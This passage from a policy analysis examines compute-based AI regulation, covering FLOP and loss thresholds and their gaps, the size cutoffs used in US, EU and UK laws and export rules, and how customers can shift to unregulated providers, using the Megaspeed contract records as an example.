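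The newest evidence is about pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's results for models going back to GPT-3.5 and proposed loss as a shared measure for safety standards. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculated that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

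Efficiency may not be improving seven times as fast, because loss also falls when a developer trains with more compute. The forum commenter gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of saved-up research to much larger runs. That explanation fits the timing, though gw doesn't claim to have proved it. To lower a FLOP threshold by the right amount, a regulator would need to know both the loss and the training compute of each of these models.

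A cutoff based on loss instead of FLOP would have one clear advantage, which is that loss includes efficiency gains and a compute figure doesn't, as a staff member of the evaluation group METR pointed out in a comment quoted by thezvi (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. But loss leaves out everything that happens after pretraining, as Kaplan (2026), writing for Anthropic, noted in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that among open-weight models (those anyone can download) with equal pretraining loss, capability still rose about half as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier.

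A simpler objection to using loss in a rule on compute operators is that an operator can count chip-hours but can't measure the loss of a model it isn't allowed to look at. Loss could work as a limit for developers, but the operator's cutoff would still have to be in compute.

### Work that doesn't resemble one large training run

The formula assumes that a developer makes a capable model in one long run on one set of chips. This was a fair approximation when pretraining took 90–99% of all training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, but it is now much less accurate.

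Fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model with further training, typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for pretraining, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). For a model pretrained with 10^26 FLOP, that is at most 10^24 FLOP, or 325 H100s running for 90 days. A developer could download a powerful model, remove its safeguards and train it for a harmful purpose without coming near the cutoff.

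Reinforcement learning can add far more capability for the compute it uses. The model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training reinforces whatever led to good scores. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o, using less than 10% as much compute for this stage as it had used to train GPT-4o. The score on a test of graduate-level science questions rose from 48% for GPT-4o to 77% for o1. This stage is no longer always small. According to Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, xAI reportedly used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining when it made Grok 4, although Ord thought the extra compute had improved the model surprisingly little.

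Reinforcement learning compute is easy to add to the total if it all appears on one bill. A cutoff on cluster size is harder to apply, because reinforcement learning needs fewer updates between machines than pretraining and can run on hardware that is more spread out. Much of the work is generating attempts at tasks, which would probably look to an operator like serving a model to users.

Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the large model's abilities with about 3% of the training compute. A rule that counts only the small model's training run leaves out most of the compute that produced its abilities.

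Using more compute to run a model can also substitute for using more to train it, because a reasoning model that works on a problem for longer often gives a better answer. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might use 10,000 times as much compute per answer and perform like a model trained with 10^27 FLOP. Current methods often stop improving well before that, and the cost would be too high for everyday use, but someone who wanted help with one dangerous task might pay it. The chips running the model can be in many places and belong to many companies, so Ord expected customer checks to become less effective. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the existing training-compute thresholds it reviewed attaches any duty to inference.

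The 10^26 calculation still has some use. Ord and Epoch AI both still expect the most capable models to come from the developers that use the most compute, and a regulator can estimate how much they will use before training starts. The cutoff is a reasonable way to choose which customers to examine more closely, but a poor basis for deciding that everyone below it is harmless.

Ord considered adding a second, lower threshold, such as 10^24 FLOP, for models whose developers have trained them to use a lot of compute per answer. He worried that this would make the rule more complicated and blur a clear boundary. It would also change which compute operators have to comply. SK Telecom's fleet of roughly 1,000 Blackwell chips, one of the smallest with a published size, could perform 10^24 operations in about 12 days. An operator can't tell from a bill what kind of model a customer is training,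 so it would have to ask every customer using that much compute and mostly accept the answer.

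## Size cutoffs that laws and proposals have used

Governments have written size cutoffs for data centers, chip buyers and cloud companies. The cutoffs in the table range from the equivalent of about 350 H100s to about 500,000, a difference of more than a thousandfold. Much of that difference comes from the drafters' goals. Some wanted to find companies that could train a frontier model, some wanted to keep chips out of China, and some only wanted data centers to stay online or report their electricity use.

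None of the cutoffs falls between 24,400 and 32,500 H100e, the range calculated earlier for a 10^26 FLOP training run lasting three to four months. The conversions use 15,832 TPP per H100 and, for power, 700 H100e per megawatt for a building full of H100s or about 1,200 for one full of GB200s.

| Rule | Who it binds | Cutoff | In H100e | Companies expected | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Anyone with a large cluster | 10^20 operations per second | 50,500 | None stated | Revoked January 2025 |
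| US reporting rule (2024) | US companies and people with a large cluster | Over 10^20 operations per second | 50,500 | 0 to 15, including developers | Proposed, apparently never finalized |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Cluster operators | 10^20 operations per second, plus a test of customer use | 50,500 | Probably about as many as the federal line | Vetoed September 2024 |
| US export framework (2025), small orders | Chip recipients | 26.9 million TPP a year | 1,700 | None stated | Never enforced, rescinded November 2026 |
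| Same framework, allied countries | Chip recipients | 253 million TPP | 16,000 | None stated | Same |
| US draft export rule (2026) | Foreign chip buyers | 1,000, 100,000 and 200,000 chips | 2,500, 250,000 and 500,000, if all are GB300s | Unknown | Withdrawn March 2026 |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Data-center operators | 1 MW, or 10 MW if only for own use | 700–1,200, or 7,000–12,000 | About 64 that house other companies' machines | Introduced November 2025 |
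| EU NIS2 directive | Cloud and data-center companies | 50 staff, or over €10 million in both turnover and assets | No fixed equivalent | Most commercial GPU clouds in the EU | In force through national laws |
| EU Energy Efficiency Directive | Data-center owners and operators | 500 kW | 350–600 | Unknown | In force |
| EU designation of suppliers to banks | Named companies | None | None | 19 on the first list | In force |
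| White House accord (2026) | Companies that sign | None | None | 6 reported in December | Voluntary |

### The cluster line in the 2023 executive order

Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to collect reports from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster. The reports would give each cluster's location and total computing power. A cluster was large if its machines were in one data center, its network ran at over 100 gigabits per second, and its theoretical peak speed was 10^20 operations per second. On H100s at 8 bits, that is

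10^20 ÷ (1.979 × 10^15) ≈ 50,500 chips

The order didn't specify how many bits each operation should use, or whether to count the sparsity shortcut that doubles a chip's advertised speed, so an operator could calculate quite different computing speeds for the same building.

| How the operator counts speed | Chips needed to reach the line |
|---|---|
| H100, 8-bit, with sparsity | 25,300 |
| H100, 8-bit, dense | 50,500 |
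| H100, 16-bit, dense | 101,000 |
| GB200, 8-bit, dense | 19,900 |
| GB200, 4-bit, dense | 10,000 |

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a reporting rule to carry out the order (Federal Register, 2024). The proposed rule excluded sparsity but still didn't specify a bit length. It refers to a cluster's theoretical maximum "for AI training", which could mean the fastest format the chip offers or the format developers normally train in. Stating the threshold in TPP would have avoided this ambiguity, because TPP already adjusts for bit length. At 8 bits, 10^20 operations per second is 800 million TPP.

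The Bureau also raised the network speed cutoff from 100 to 300 gigabits per second (Mayer Brown, 2024). Nvidia's H100 servers usually have 400-gigabit links, while the previous generation had 200-gigabit links. The new cutoff would therefore exclude many older clusters but still cover H100 clusters. But an operator could also stay below it by choosing slower links, if it could accept slower training.

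#### What companies would have had to report

Under the proposal, a covered company would email the Bureau every quarter about any cluster above the size cutoff that it had acquired or planned to acquire in the next six months. It would do the same for any training run of more than 10^26 operations. The Bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. After its last reportable activity, the company would have to confirm for seven consecutive quarters that it had nothing new to report.

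The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information about industries that matter to national defense. The Bureau wanted to know how many US companies were building powerful models or had the hardware to do so, how safe and secure the models were, and whether the defense industry could rely on them. It had already sent a mandatory survey to known developers in January 2024, so the executive order produced some reporting before it was revoked.

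The cluster cutoff is too high to find everyone with the hardware to train a 10^26-operation model. A cluster of 32,500 H100s can train one in 90 days, but its peak 8-bit speed is 6.4 × 10^19 operations per second, about a third below the cutoff. A cluster at the cutoff would need 58 days.

This gap wouldn't matter much for American developers, because they would have to report the training run anyway. But if a developer based abroad rented 40,000 H100s from an American operator, neither would have to report, because the operator's cluster would be too small and the developer wouldn't be a covered US person. The government would learn of the run only through the separate customer-identification proposal, which also never took effect.

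The order set a much lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. The Bureau planned to cover those models in a separate survey. A training run of that size takes about 33 H100s for 90 days, so a regulator could not realistically find it by using a size cutoff on operators. Only the developer would know that the data was biological.

#### How many companies were over the line

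The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters, all of them well-resourced technology companies. It expected the reporting to take 5,000 hours a year in total. With 15 companies, that would be about 330 hours each, or roughly two months of one person's work.

A lower bound of zero was plausible in 2024. The 16,000 H100s that Meta used to train Llama 3 405B had a peak of about 3.2 × 10^19 operations per second, less than a third of the cutoff, and the Bureau thought that virtually no existing model had passed 10^26 operations.

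The estimate would be higher now. At the end of 2025, at least eight companies (the seven largest owners and Tesla) each owned more than 50,500 H100e. If CoreWeave was larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the US and Europe combined, those 15 averaged less than 57,000 each. Anywhere from none to all of them could have owned more than 50,500, for a total of 8 to 23 companies. The number with that much compute in a single cluster is probably lower, and some of these companies are not American.

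The Bureau expected more companies to exceed the thresholds over time but planned to update them. Raising the thresholds would keep the list of companies short, but models trained more efficiently could then fall below them. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024), writing for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, objected to using computing thresholds at all.

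The rule doesn't appear to have gone any further. A November 2024 copy of AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) listed it as not finalized, and President Trump revoked the underlying order two months later.

### California's two-part test

SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI, would have required operators of clusters above the same 10^20 figure to check customers who used enough compute to train a "covered model". The executive order had used the figure to call for reports from cluster owners on what they had.

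A new model was covered if training it took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The operator would collect the customer's identity, payment details, contact information and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model. It would also log IP addresses and access times, keep records for seven years, and be able to shut down everything the customer was running.

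This is close to the pair of cutoffs suggested in the previous section, one on the operator's size and one on the customer's use. But the operator cutoff was too high to include every cluster that could train a covered model. An operator with 40,000 H100s could have hosted a covered model's entire training run in 73 days without owing any of these duties. Lowering the operator cutoff to about 24,000 H100e would have closed most of that gap.

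The cost test would also have caused problems as prices fell. A 10^26 run takes about 70 million chip-hours on H100s, so it costs more than $100 million as long as an H100-hour costs more than $1.42. On GB200s it takes about 27.6 million chip-hours, so the cutoff is $3.62 per chip-hour. Two customers could train identical models on identical chips, and only the one who started before a price cut would be covered. Operators would also have had to estimate the cost, because the bill used a market average rather than their own prices.

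Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialized models might be just as dangerous. This objection concerns the bill's threshold for models, and it would apply even if the bill had set the right size cutoff for computing clusters.

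### The January 2025 export framework

The next attempt, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), set far more numerical limits. It required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions based on the buyer's country, size and security. The limits are stated in total processing performance (TPP) but convert to round numbers of H100s, so they probably began as chip counts.

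| Limit | TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Exporter must notify the Bureau of small-order shipments above this size | 3.2 million | 200 |
| Most that one recipient could get in a year as small orders | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Recipient in an allied country must have its certification sent to the Bureau | 253 million | 16,000 |
| Most that a typical middle-group country could have by the end of 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
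| Most that one approved company could have in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| Same, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| Same, end of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 |
| Same, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

#### Small orders

The exception for small orders was meant for purchases unrelated to frontier AI, such as a university or a bank buying a few racks of servers. The limit of 1,700 H100s a year fits that aim well. A buyer with 1,700 H100s would need almost five years to complete a 10^26 run, and even a buyer that bought the maximum for three years would have only 5,100.

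A single buyer therefore posed little risk, but twenty companies that each bought the maximum could pool 34,000 H100s, enough for the 90-day run. To make pooling harder, the Bureau excluded sales through distributors and transfers within a country from this exception. The buyer also had to certify that it hadn't passed the limit with other sellers, and the exporter had to send that certificate to the Bureau within 30 days. These rules still wouldn't reveal that two buyers with different names had the same owner unless someone checked.

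Because the limit was set in total processing performance (TPP), it allowed only about 670 GB200s. A customer that replaced 1,700 H100s with the same number of GB200s would therefore have needed a licence.

#### The reporting line for allied countries

Companies based in the US and 18 partner countries and territories, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could generally receive chips in those places without a licence. In return they had to certify, among other things, that they wouldn't rent a company based outside the group enough compute to train a 10^26 model. The exporter had to send this certificate to the Bureau only if the recipient was getting chips totalling 253 million TPP or more.

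A recipient at that line has 16,000 H100s and would need about 183 days for a 10^26 run. The Bureau did not say how it derived the number. The number fits the promise the companies were making, because an operator with far fewer chips could hardly rent out enough compute to break that promise. It is a stricter test than the 10^20 line, which an operator reaches only with three times as many chips.

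The framework's preamble has no estimate of how many companies would exceed any of these cutoffs. The Bureau expected about 800 more filings, but one company could file several times. Ownership figures for the end of 2025 give a loose upper limit. Owners outside the seven largest and China together had 3.4 million H100e, so no more than about 210 of them could have had at least 16,000 H100e each. The real number is certainly much lower, because a few large neoclouds held a good part of that total.

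#### Limits that grow with the frontier

For most other countries outside the arms-embargoed group, the Bureau capped each country's total at 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, which a country could double by giving the US government security assurances. The executive order's cluster threshold is equivalent to about 800 million TPP, so the base cap would have limited a country to about one reportable cluster, apart from chips imported under separate authorizations.

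A company in such a country could get much more as a "validated end user" under the trusted data center authorization described earlier. In its questions and answers on the framework, the Bureau of Industry and Security said an approved company would have its own allocation, which wouldn't count toward the country's total.

These company allocations are the table's best example of a cutoff with a published reason. The Bureau estimated how large a cluster the most advanced models would need over the next three years, then set each limit about 12 months behind that estimate. The allocation tripled between early 2025 and early 2026 and was due to reach eight times its starting value in 2027.

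Even with that growth, the forecast seems to have been too low. If the limits were a year behind, the allocation for the end of 2026 should match the largest clusters at the end of 2025. The allocation was 270,000 H100s, while Amazon's Indiana campus for Anthropic already had about 470,000 H100e. The comparison is imperfect because a campus may not work as a single cluster. Still, a dated schedule let operators plan ahead, and anyone could check it against what had been built.

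For approved companies based in the US or a partner country, the Bureau used percentages instead. They could put at most 25% of their AI computing power outside the partner group and at most 7% in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. A percentage doesn't need updating for faster chips, but the allowance grows with a company's fleet, so the largest companies get the largest allowances. Under this authorization, an operator with 2 million H100e could put 140,000 in one country outside the group, while a neocloud with 50,000 could put only 3,500 there.

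#### A cutoff that stayed on the books

The framework took effect on 13 January 2025, and most compliance was due by 15 May. Two days before that deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined that announcement a year later. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded that the framework remained legally in effect until the Department formally rescinded it.

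For about 18 months, exporters faced limits that were still in the regulations but that no official was enforcing. The November 2026 rule ended this by removing most of the framework. According to Morrison Foerster, it kept the worldwide reach of US controls over chips that foreign factories make with American technology, as well as an exception for chip manufacturing. The rule also has its own cutoff of 12 million TPP for data centers serving Chinese companies.

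### The 2026 draft that counted chips

In between, the Trump administration considered another worldwide system for chip exports. In early March 2026 reporters saw a draft that set cutoffs by number of chips. According to a summary of the reporting by TrendForce, a market research firm, orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would get a fairly light review. If one company sought more than 200,000 GB300s in one country, the host government would have to take part in the approval, and only allies that made security commitments and invested in American AI infrastructure would qualify.

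For the middle size ranges, Alper and Nellis reported for Reuters that buyers wanting up to 100,000 chips would need assurances from their government, and that installations of up to 200,000 chips could involve visits by US export officials.

In the most original part, small buyers would qualify for the exemption only if they used software that stopped their chips from linking to others to form a cluster. This addresses the weakness of the 2025 small-order exception. A hundred buyers with 1,000 GB300s each would have about 250,000 H100e between them, but they couldn't easily combine the chips for one training run. The condition would work only if a determined buyer couldn't remove the software. It also wouldn't stop buyers from running finished models, which needs much less communication between machines.

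A cutoff based on the number of chips is easy to understand and to check against an invoice, but it allows more computing power below the cutoff as chips improve. The draft may have limited this problem by naming the GB300, if it also had a way to convert other chips into GB300 equivalents.

Whether a company reaches the upper cutoff also depends on how it spreads its sites across countries. Nscale plans to supply Microsoft with about 200,000 chips in several countries, including the United States. Although that total seems to be at the very top of the scale, Nscale might not come near the limit in any one country.

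The Commerce Department withdrew the draft on 13 March, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). An administration official described the discussions about it as preliminary. A week earlier, the Department had promised that any new rules would not resemble the "burdensome" 2025 framework, but people familiar with the draft told Reuters that it seemed burdensome too (Freifeld, 2026). A former official thought the withdrawal reflected disagreement inside the administration about how to combine AI dominance with national security.

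### Megawatts and staff numbers in Europe

European cutoffs are much lower, mainly because their drafters wanted to save energy or protect services that people depend on, and weren't thinking about AI training. A data center full of ordinary servers matters as much for those aims as one full of H100s.

#### The UK's megawatt thresholds

The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, would bring data centers under the country's rules for essential services, requiring operators to manage security risks and report serious incidents. It covers data centers with a rated IT load (the power available to the computers) of at least 1 megawatt, or at least 10 megawatts if a company uses the building only for its own computing. Operators can check the parliamentary record for the bill's current stage and the start date of each duty.

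The split makes sense for its aim, because the failure of a shared data center can take down the systems of many unrelated businesses at once, while the failure of a private one mainly hurts its owner. The distinction matters less for AI oversight, because a developer can train a dangerous model as easily in a private data center as in a shared one. Ten megawatts is enough to power 7,000 to 12,000 H100e, so the largest training sites would be covered whether they are shared or private.

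In its 2025 policy statement on the bill, the government estimated that the 1-megawatt cutoff would cover 64 operators of shared data centers, with 182 sites. A British list of frontier-scale compute operators would need far fewer companies, and most of the 64 probably have few or no AI chips.

The data-center operator in this bill is the landlord in the rental chain described earlier. The company that owns the chips inside might have no duties under this part of the bill, but it could still have some as a cloud provider, because the UK's existing rules cover all but small cloud companies.

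#### The EU's company-size test

The EU's NIS2 directive, a 2022 cybersecurity law, covers cloud computing and data-center services among other sectors. It uses the EU's general definition of a small company to set its cutoff, so a cloud provider is exempt if it has fewer than 50 staff and either its yearly turnover or its balance-sheet total is no more than €10 million. Larger companies must manage cybersecurity risks and report significant incidents, and the largest face closer supervision.

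Staff numbers are a poor measure of compute, because a small team can run a great many chips. The financial part of the test helps. At the $5 per chip-hour that Heim and Egan assumed, and counting a euro as a dollar, €10 million a year is the income from

10,000,000 ÷ (5 × 8,760) ≈ 230 H100s

rented out around the clock. Even at half that price it would be fewer than 500. Most commercial GPU clouds in the EU should therefore be covered, including many that are far too small to train a frontier model.

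A new company can own a large cluster and still count as small. A neocloud with 40 employees that has just installed 10,000 H100s and has no paying customers yet would have a balance sheet far over the limit, but it would still qualify because its turnover is below €10 million. Under the EU's general definition, a company also usually changes category only after passing the limits two years in a row. CoreWeave doubled its fleet in nine months, so a provider could grow substantially before its category changes.

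For cybersecurity, this delay is a tolerable drawback of using a definition that every European company already knows. The test also counts the staff and turnover of companies in the same group, so a large telecoms company can't avoid the rules by putting its GPUs in a small subsidiary. A compute regulator could use the NIS2 registers as a starting list of cloud companies, but would then have to ask each one how many AI chips it has.

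#### The 500-kilowatt line for energy reporting

The EU's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive has the lowest cutoff in the table, at 500 kilowatts of installed IT power demand. Data centers at or above that size must report information each year for a European database, including their energy use, water use, waste heat and share of renewable power. Sites used only for defense or civil protection are exempt.

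Half a megawatt is enough to power 350 H100s, or GB200s equivalent to about 600 H100s. It is a reasonable size at which to start measuring electricity and waste heat, though it has no particular meaning for AI. The duty is light enough that covering too many sites does little harm.

The reports could still help a compute regulator find buildings it doesn't know about. A site whose power demand jumps from 2 to 40 megawatts in a year is worth asking about, whoever owns it. But the regulator would need permission to use the site-level data, and the reports wouldn't show which company runs the chips.

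### Naming companies instead

A government can also name the companies it wants to bind instead of setting a size cutoff. This avoids most of the arithmetic above, and companies can't escape by splitting a fleet or staying just under the cutoff. Officials still have to decide which companies to name and notice when the list is out of date.

#### Suppliers to European banks

The EU does this for technology suppliers that its financial sector depends on. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), financial firms keep registers of their technology suppliers. The EU's financial supervisors use these registers to see which suppliers many firms rely on. The supervisors consider how much damage a supplier's failure would do, how important its customers are, whether it supports critical functions, and how easily customers could replace it. Suppliers that meet the criteria become "critical"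 providers under direct EU oversight.

DORA's first list, published in November 2025, had 19 companies. It included the European cloud businesses of four of the five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle), along with the data-center landlords Equinix and Digital Realty. It didn't include Meta or any neocloud. Those omissions are right for DORA's purpose, because few banks would stop working if CoreWeave went offline.

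The method may be more useful to a compute regulator than the list. The regulator could ask a handful of large AI developers which companies supply their compute, instead of asking hundreds of providers how many chips they own. The developers' answers would immediately identify CoreWeave. But the regulator wouldn't ask a developer that nobody had heard of, so it could miss that developer's supplier.

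#### Approving data centers one at a time

US export officials tried approving companies by name before they turned to the 2025 allocations. *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (Federal Register, 2024) set up the first version of the validated end-user scheme for data centers, under which the Bureau of Industry and Security would publish the names of approved companies.

To apply, a company had to list its current and potential customers, disclose business ties to blacklisted organizations, and describe its security, network and suppliers. Its government had to give assurances to the United States. After approval, the company would have to accept inspections and report twice a year on its chips, how it used them and who its customers were.

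This gives officials far more information than a chip count and lets them set different conditions for each company. One suggested condition was a ban on supplying computing power above certain thresholds to entities of concern, so naming companies individually would still involve numerical cutoffs. The January 2025 framework also tightened the rules for cases where one company owned the chips and another operated them, requiring both to get approval.

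Vetting every operator this way would be slow. It is manageable for companies that want something from the government, since they have a reason to apply and answer questions. Operators would get no such reward under a domestic oversight rule, and those that would rather not be supervised won't volunteer.

#### The White House accord

The newest list of companies is also the shortest, with six names. President Trump and a group of AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

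This list covers frontier developers very well, including the companies behind all five developers whose compute Epoch AI estimated, but it leaves out major compute operators such as Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. By Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025, three companies on the list, Google, Meta and SpaceX, together owned about 7.9 million H100e, or 39% of the world total. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little, and Nvidia mainly sells chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle had another 34%, including most of the machines OpenAI was using.

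The commitments concern a company's own controls, so there was no strong reason to include a cloud provider just because it rents out chips. Reusing the six names for a duty such as customer identification would be a mistake, because OpenAI's auditors, for example, would have no reason to look at Microsoft's other customers.

Lists of names also go out of date, as SpaceX's move into renting out chips showed. A regulator could combine the two methods by requiring short reports from every company above a low size cutoff, then naming the companies that need closer supervision. The reports would show when a new operator had become important, and officials could leave a company like Tesla off the list or add a smaller neocloud with a worrying customer.

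## What happens when customers move to providers outside the rule

Any list or size cutoff leaves some operators out, and a customer who wants to avoid the rule can rent from one of them. A regulator could therefore regulate the owners of nearly all the world's compute and still miss much of the activity it cares about.

### Coverage of compute and coverage of activity

So far, coverage has meant the share of compute that the bound operators hold. A regulator worried about a specific activity, such as large training runs by customers nobody has identified, also needs to know

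activity coverage = runs of concern on bound operators' machines ÷ all runs of concern

Compute coverage and activity coverage match only if the customers of concern are spread across operators in proportion to each operator's compute. Suppose the bound operators hold 90% of compute, and ten developers each want to train a model with 10^26 FLOP without showing identification. Before the rule, nine rent from the operators it will bind. Five of those nine then move to operators outside the rule. Activity coverage drops from 90% to 40%, but compute coverage is still 90% because no chips have changed owners.

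The unbound operators would have plenty of room for those five on paper. If bound operators held 90% of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, the other 10% would be 2 million. The earlier calculation put a 10^26 run at 32,500 H100s for 90 days, so

2,000,000 ÷ 32,500 ≈ 60 runs at once

or about 250 a year. Even 90% is optimistic. The seven largest owners held 78%, which leaves 4.4 million H100e, enough for about 135 runs at once.

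These are upper limits because they include every chip outside the rule, as if all of them were in one pool that anyone could rent. The table removes the chips a developer couldn't use. Only the share of chips running comes from data (Epoch AI's estimate of 12 to 16 million out of 20 million), and the other percentages are guesses.

| Chips that are also... | Share kept | H100e left | Runs at once |
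|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the rule | | 2,000,000 | 61 |
| Running | 70% | 1,400,000 | 43 |
| In a large enough cluster | 50% | 700,000 | 21 |
| Unsold | 10% | 70,000 | 2 |
| Owned by a willing provider | 50% | 35,000 | 1 |

The cluster requirement matters because a training run needs fast connections between its chips. Twenty providers with 20,000 H100s each would have 400,000 between them, but none could finish the run alone in 90 days. Each would need about five months, so a developer willing to wait that long would have more providers to choose from than the table shows.

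Most chips in large clusters are already rented out, including nearly all of CoreWeave's. Chinese companies can rent Nvidia chips abroad or buy the weaker cards that US rules allow, but they are finding both in short supply, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026).

The provider must also be willing to take the customer. Downing reports that Nvidia's overseas cloud partners face a quota requiring at least 51% of their business to be non-Chinese. If the quota applies to capacity, a partner with 100,000 H100e could still rent 49,000 to Chinese customers, which is enough for a 10^26 run.

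The drop from 60 runs to one depends heavily on the guesses behind it. If 30% of the chips were unsold instead of 10%, there would be room for three runs. The shortage of unsold chips also helps a regulator only for a while, because a customer with enough money can pay a provider in advance to install new ones.

### The argument that the remaining providers are too small to matter

Some regulators may ignore the smaller providers because frontier training needs sites that few companies own. Figures for the end of 2025 strongly support this argument. Each of the five frontier developers Epoch AI studied used between 0.62 and 1.74 million H100e, so all 2 million H100e in the example would supply only about three developers the size of the smallest, SpaceXAI. The five hyperscalers operated at least 78% of the compute used by the five developers in the study.

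The argument fails if the rule covers only the hyperscalers, because that would leave out SpaceX and CoreWeave. At the end of 2025, CoreWeave was running more compute than SpaceXAI used.

Adding CoreWeave and SpaceX to the list makes the argument much stronger, but Nebius and Nscale plan to grow into the same size range. Both have promised much of their capacity to very large customers, so an unknown developer couldn't rent all of it now, but they will still have the chips when those contracts end.

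Even if only the largest owners can train the most advanced models, a regulator may care about less advanced ones. A 10^26 training run needs only about a twentieth of the compute SpaceXAI was using, and many more operators have that much. A regulator can probably ignore most small providers if it only wants to monitor the most advanced models, but not if it wants to find every run above a fixed threshold.

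### The argument that customers will gather where there are no checks

Most customers choose a cloud provider based on price, reliability and whether chips are available, but those who want to avoid checks will accept worse terms from a provider that doesn't check its customers. Providers outside the rule could therefore end up with a small share of all customers but a large share of the ones a regulator wants to find.

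How many customers move probably depends on how much the rule burdens them. If the failure costs that Nanos, Shan and Cheang estimated also apply to larger clusters, using a lower-rated provider would add about $50 million to the cost of a $350 million run. Few honest developers would pay that to avoid an identity check, but a company that would otherwise get no chips might.

A determined customer may not need to move. Tim Fist, then at the Center for a New American Security, pointed out in Welch's *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* (2024) that anyone who can afford a frontier training run can also afford false documents and shell companies. Some customers of concern will therefore stay with providers the rule covers, under another name. Extending the rule to more providers wouldn't identify these customers, but better customer checks might.

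Fist also warned that customers can often replace American cloud services with foreign ones. In those cases, he thought the US might do better to keep customers on American services, where it could monitor them and still had some leverage. A ban gives customers a much stronger reason to leave than a registration requirement does, and once they leave, the regulator no longer gets information about them.

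### Chinese companies renting chips abroad

The best evidence that customers move comes from US export controls, which until November 2026 didn't fully cover Chinese companies that rented restricted chips in other countries. Oracle, for example, rents compute to ByteDance.

Chinese companies also appear to react to rules before they take effect. In November 2026, a major Chinese cloud provider was discussing reserving capacity abroad because it feared new US restrictions, according to a Reuters report in International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026). Other companies had approached data-center operators, and smaller AI laboratories were considering similar deals, including in Southeast Asia. Reuters cited three people familiar with the matter and gave no quantities.

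#### The Megaspeed records

The most detailed case is Megaspeed, a Singapore neocloud founded in 2023, too late to appear on a 2022 list of compute operators. Nvidia approved it as a partner within four days of its creation, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026).

Reuters reviewed internal records of 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth about $13.3 billion. The total includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping deals, so it isn't revenue. One of the main customers was Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Apex made about $4.2 billion in advance payments to Megaspeed and other companies for capacity in Southeast Asia, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with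 Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026).

The table lists some of the largest entries from The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). The last column is an estimate that assumes 72 chips in each Blackwell system, 2.5 H100e per Blackwell chip and eight chips in each older server. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100.

| Entry | Amount | Quantity | Estimated H100e |
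|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit from Apex, March 2025 | $2.12 billion | 615 systems | 111,000 |
| Deposit from Apex, March 2025 | $1.52 billion | 440 Blackwell systems | 79,000 |
| Extra capacity for Apex, due by 28 February 2026 | $1.1 billion | 44,820 petaflops | 45,000 |
| Megaspeed's purchase of GB300 systems, July 2025 | $804 million | 249 systems | 45,000 |
| Megaspeed's two largest purchases of H100 servers | $843 million | 3,450 servers | 27,600 |
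| Megaspeed's two largest purchases of H200 servers | $746 million | 3,066 servers | 24,500 |

The first three rows list capacity that Apex wanted to use, and the last three list machines that Megaspeed wanted to buy, so adding all six would count some chips twice. The two deposits may also overlap, because both belong to amendments to the same agreement, which runs until March 2028.

Two of the entries fit together closely. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second, and a GB300 chip can do about 2.5 petaflops at 16 bits. The capacity of the 249 systems is therefore

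249 × 72 × 2.5 = 44,820 petaflops

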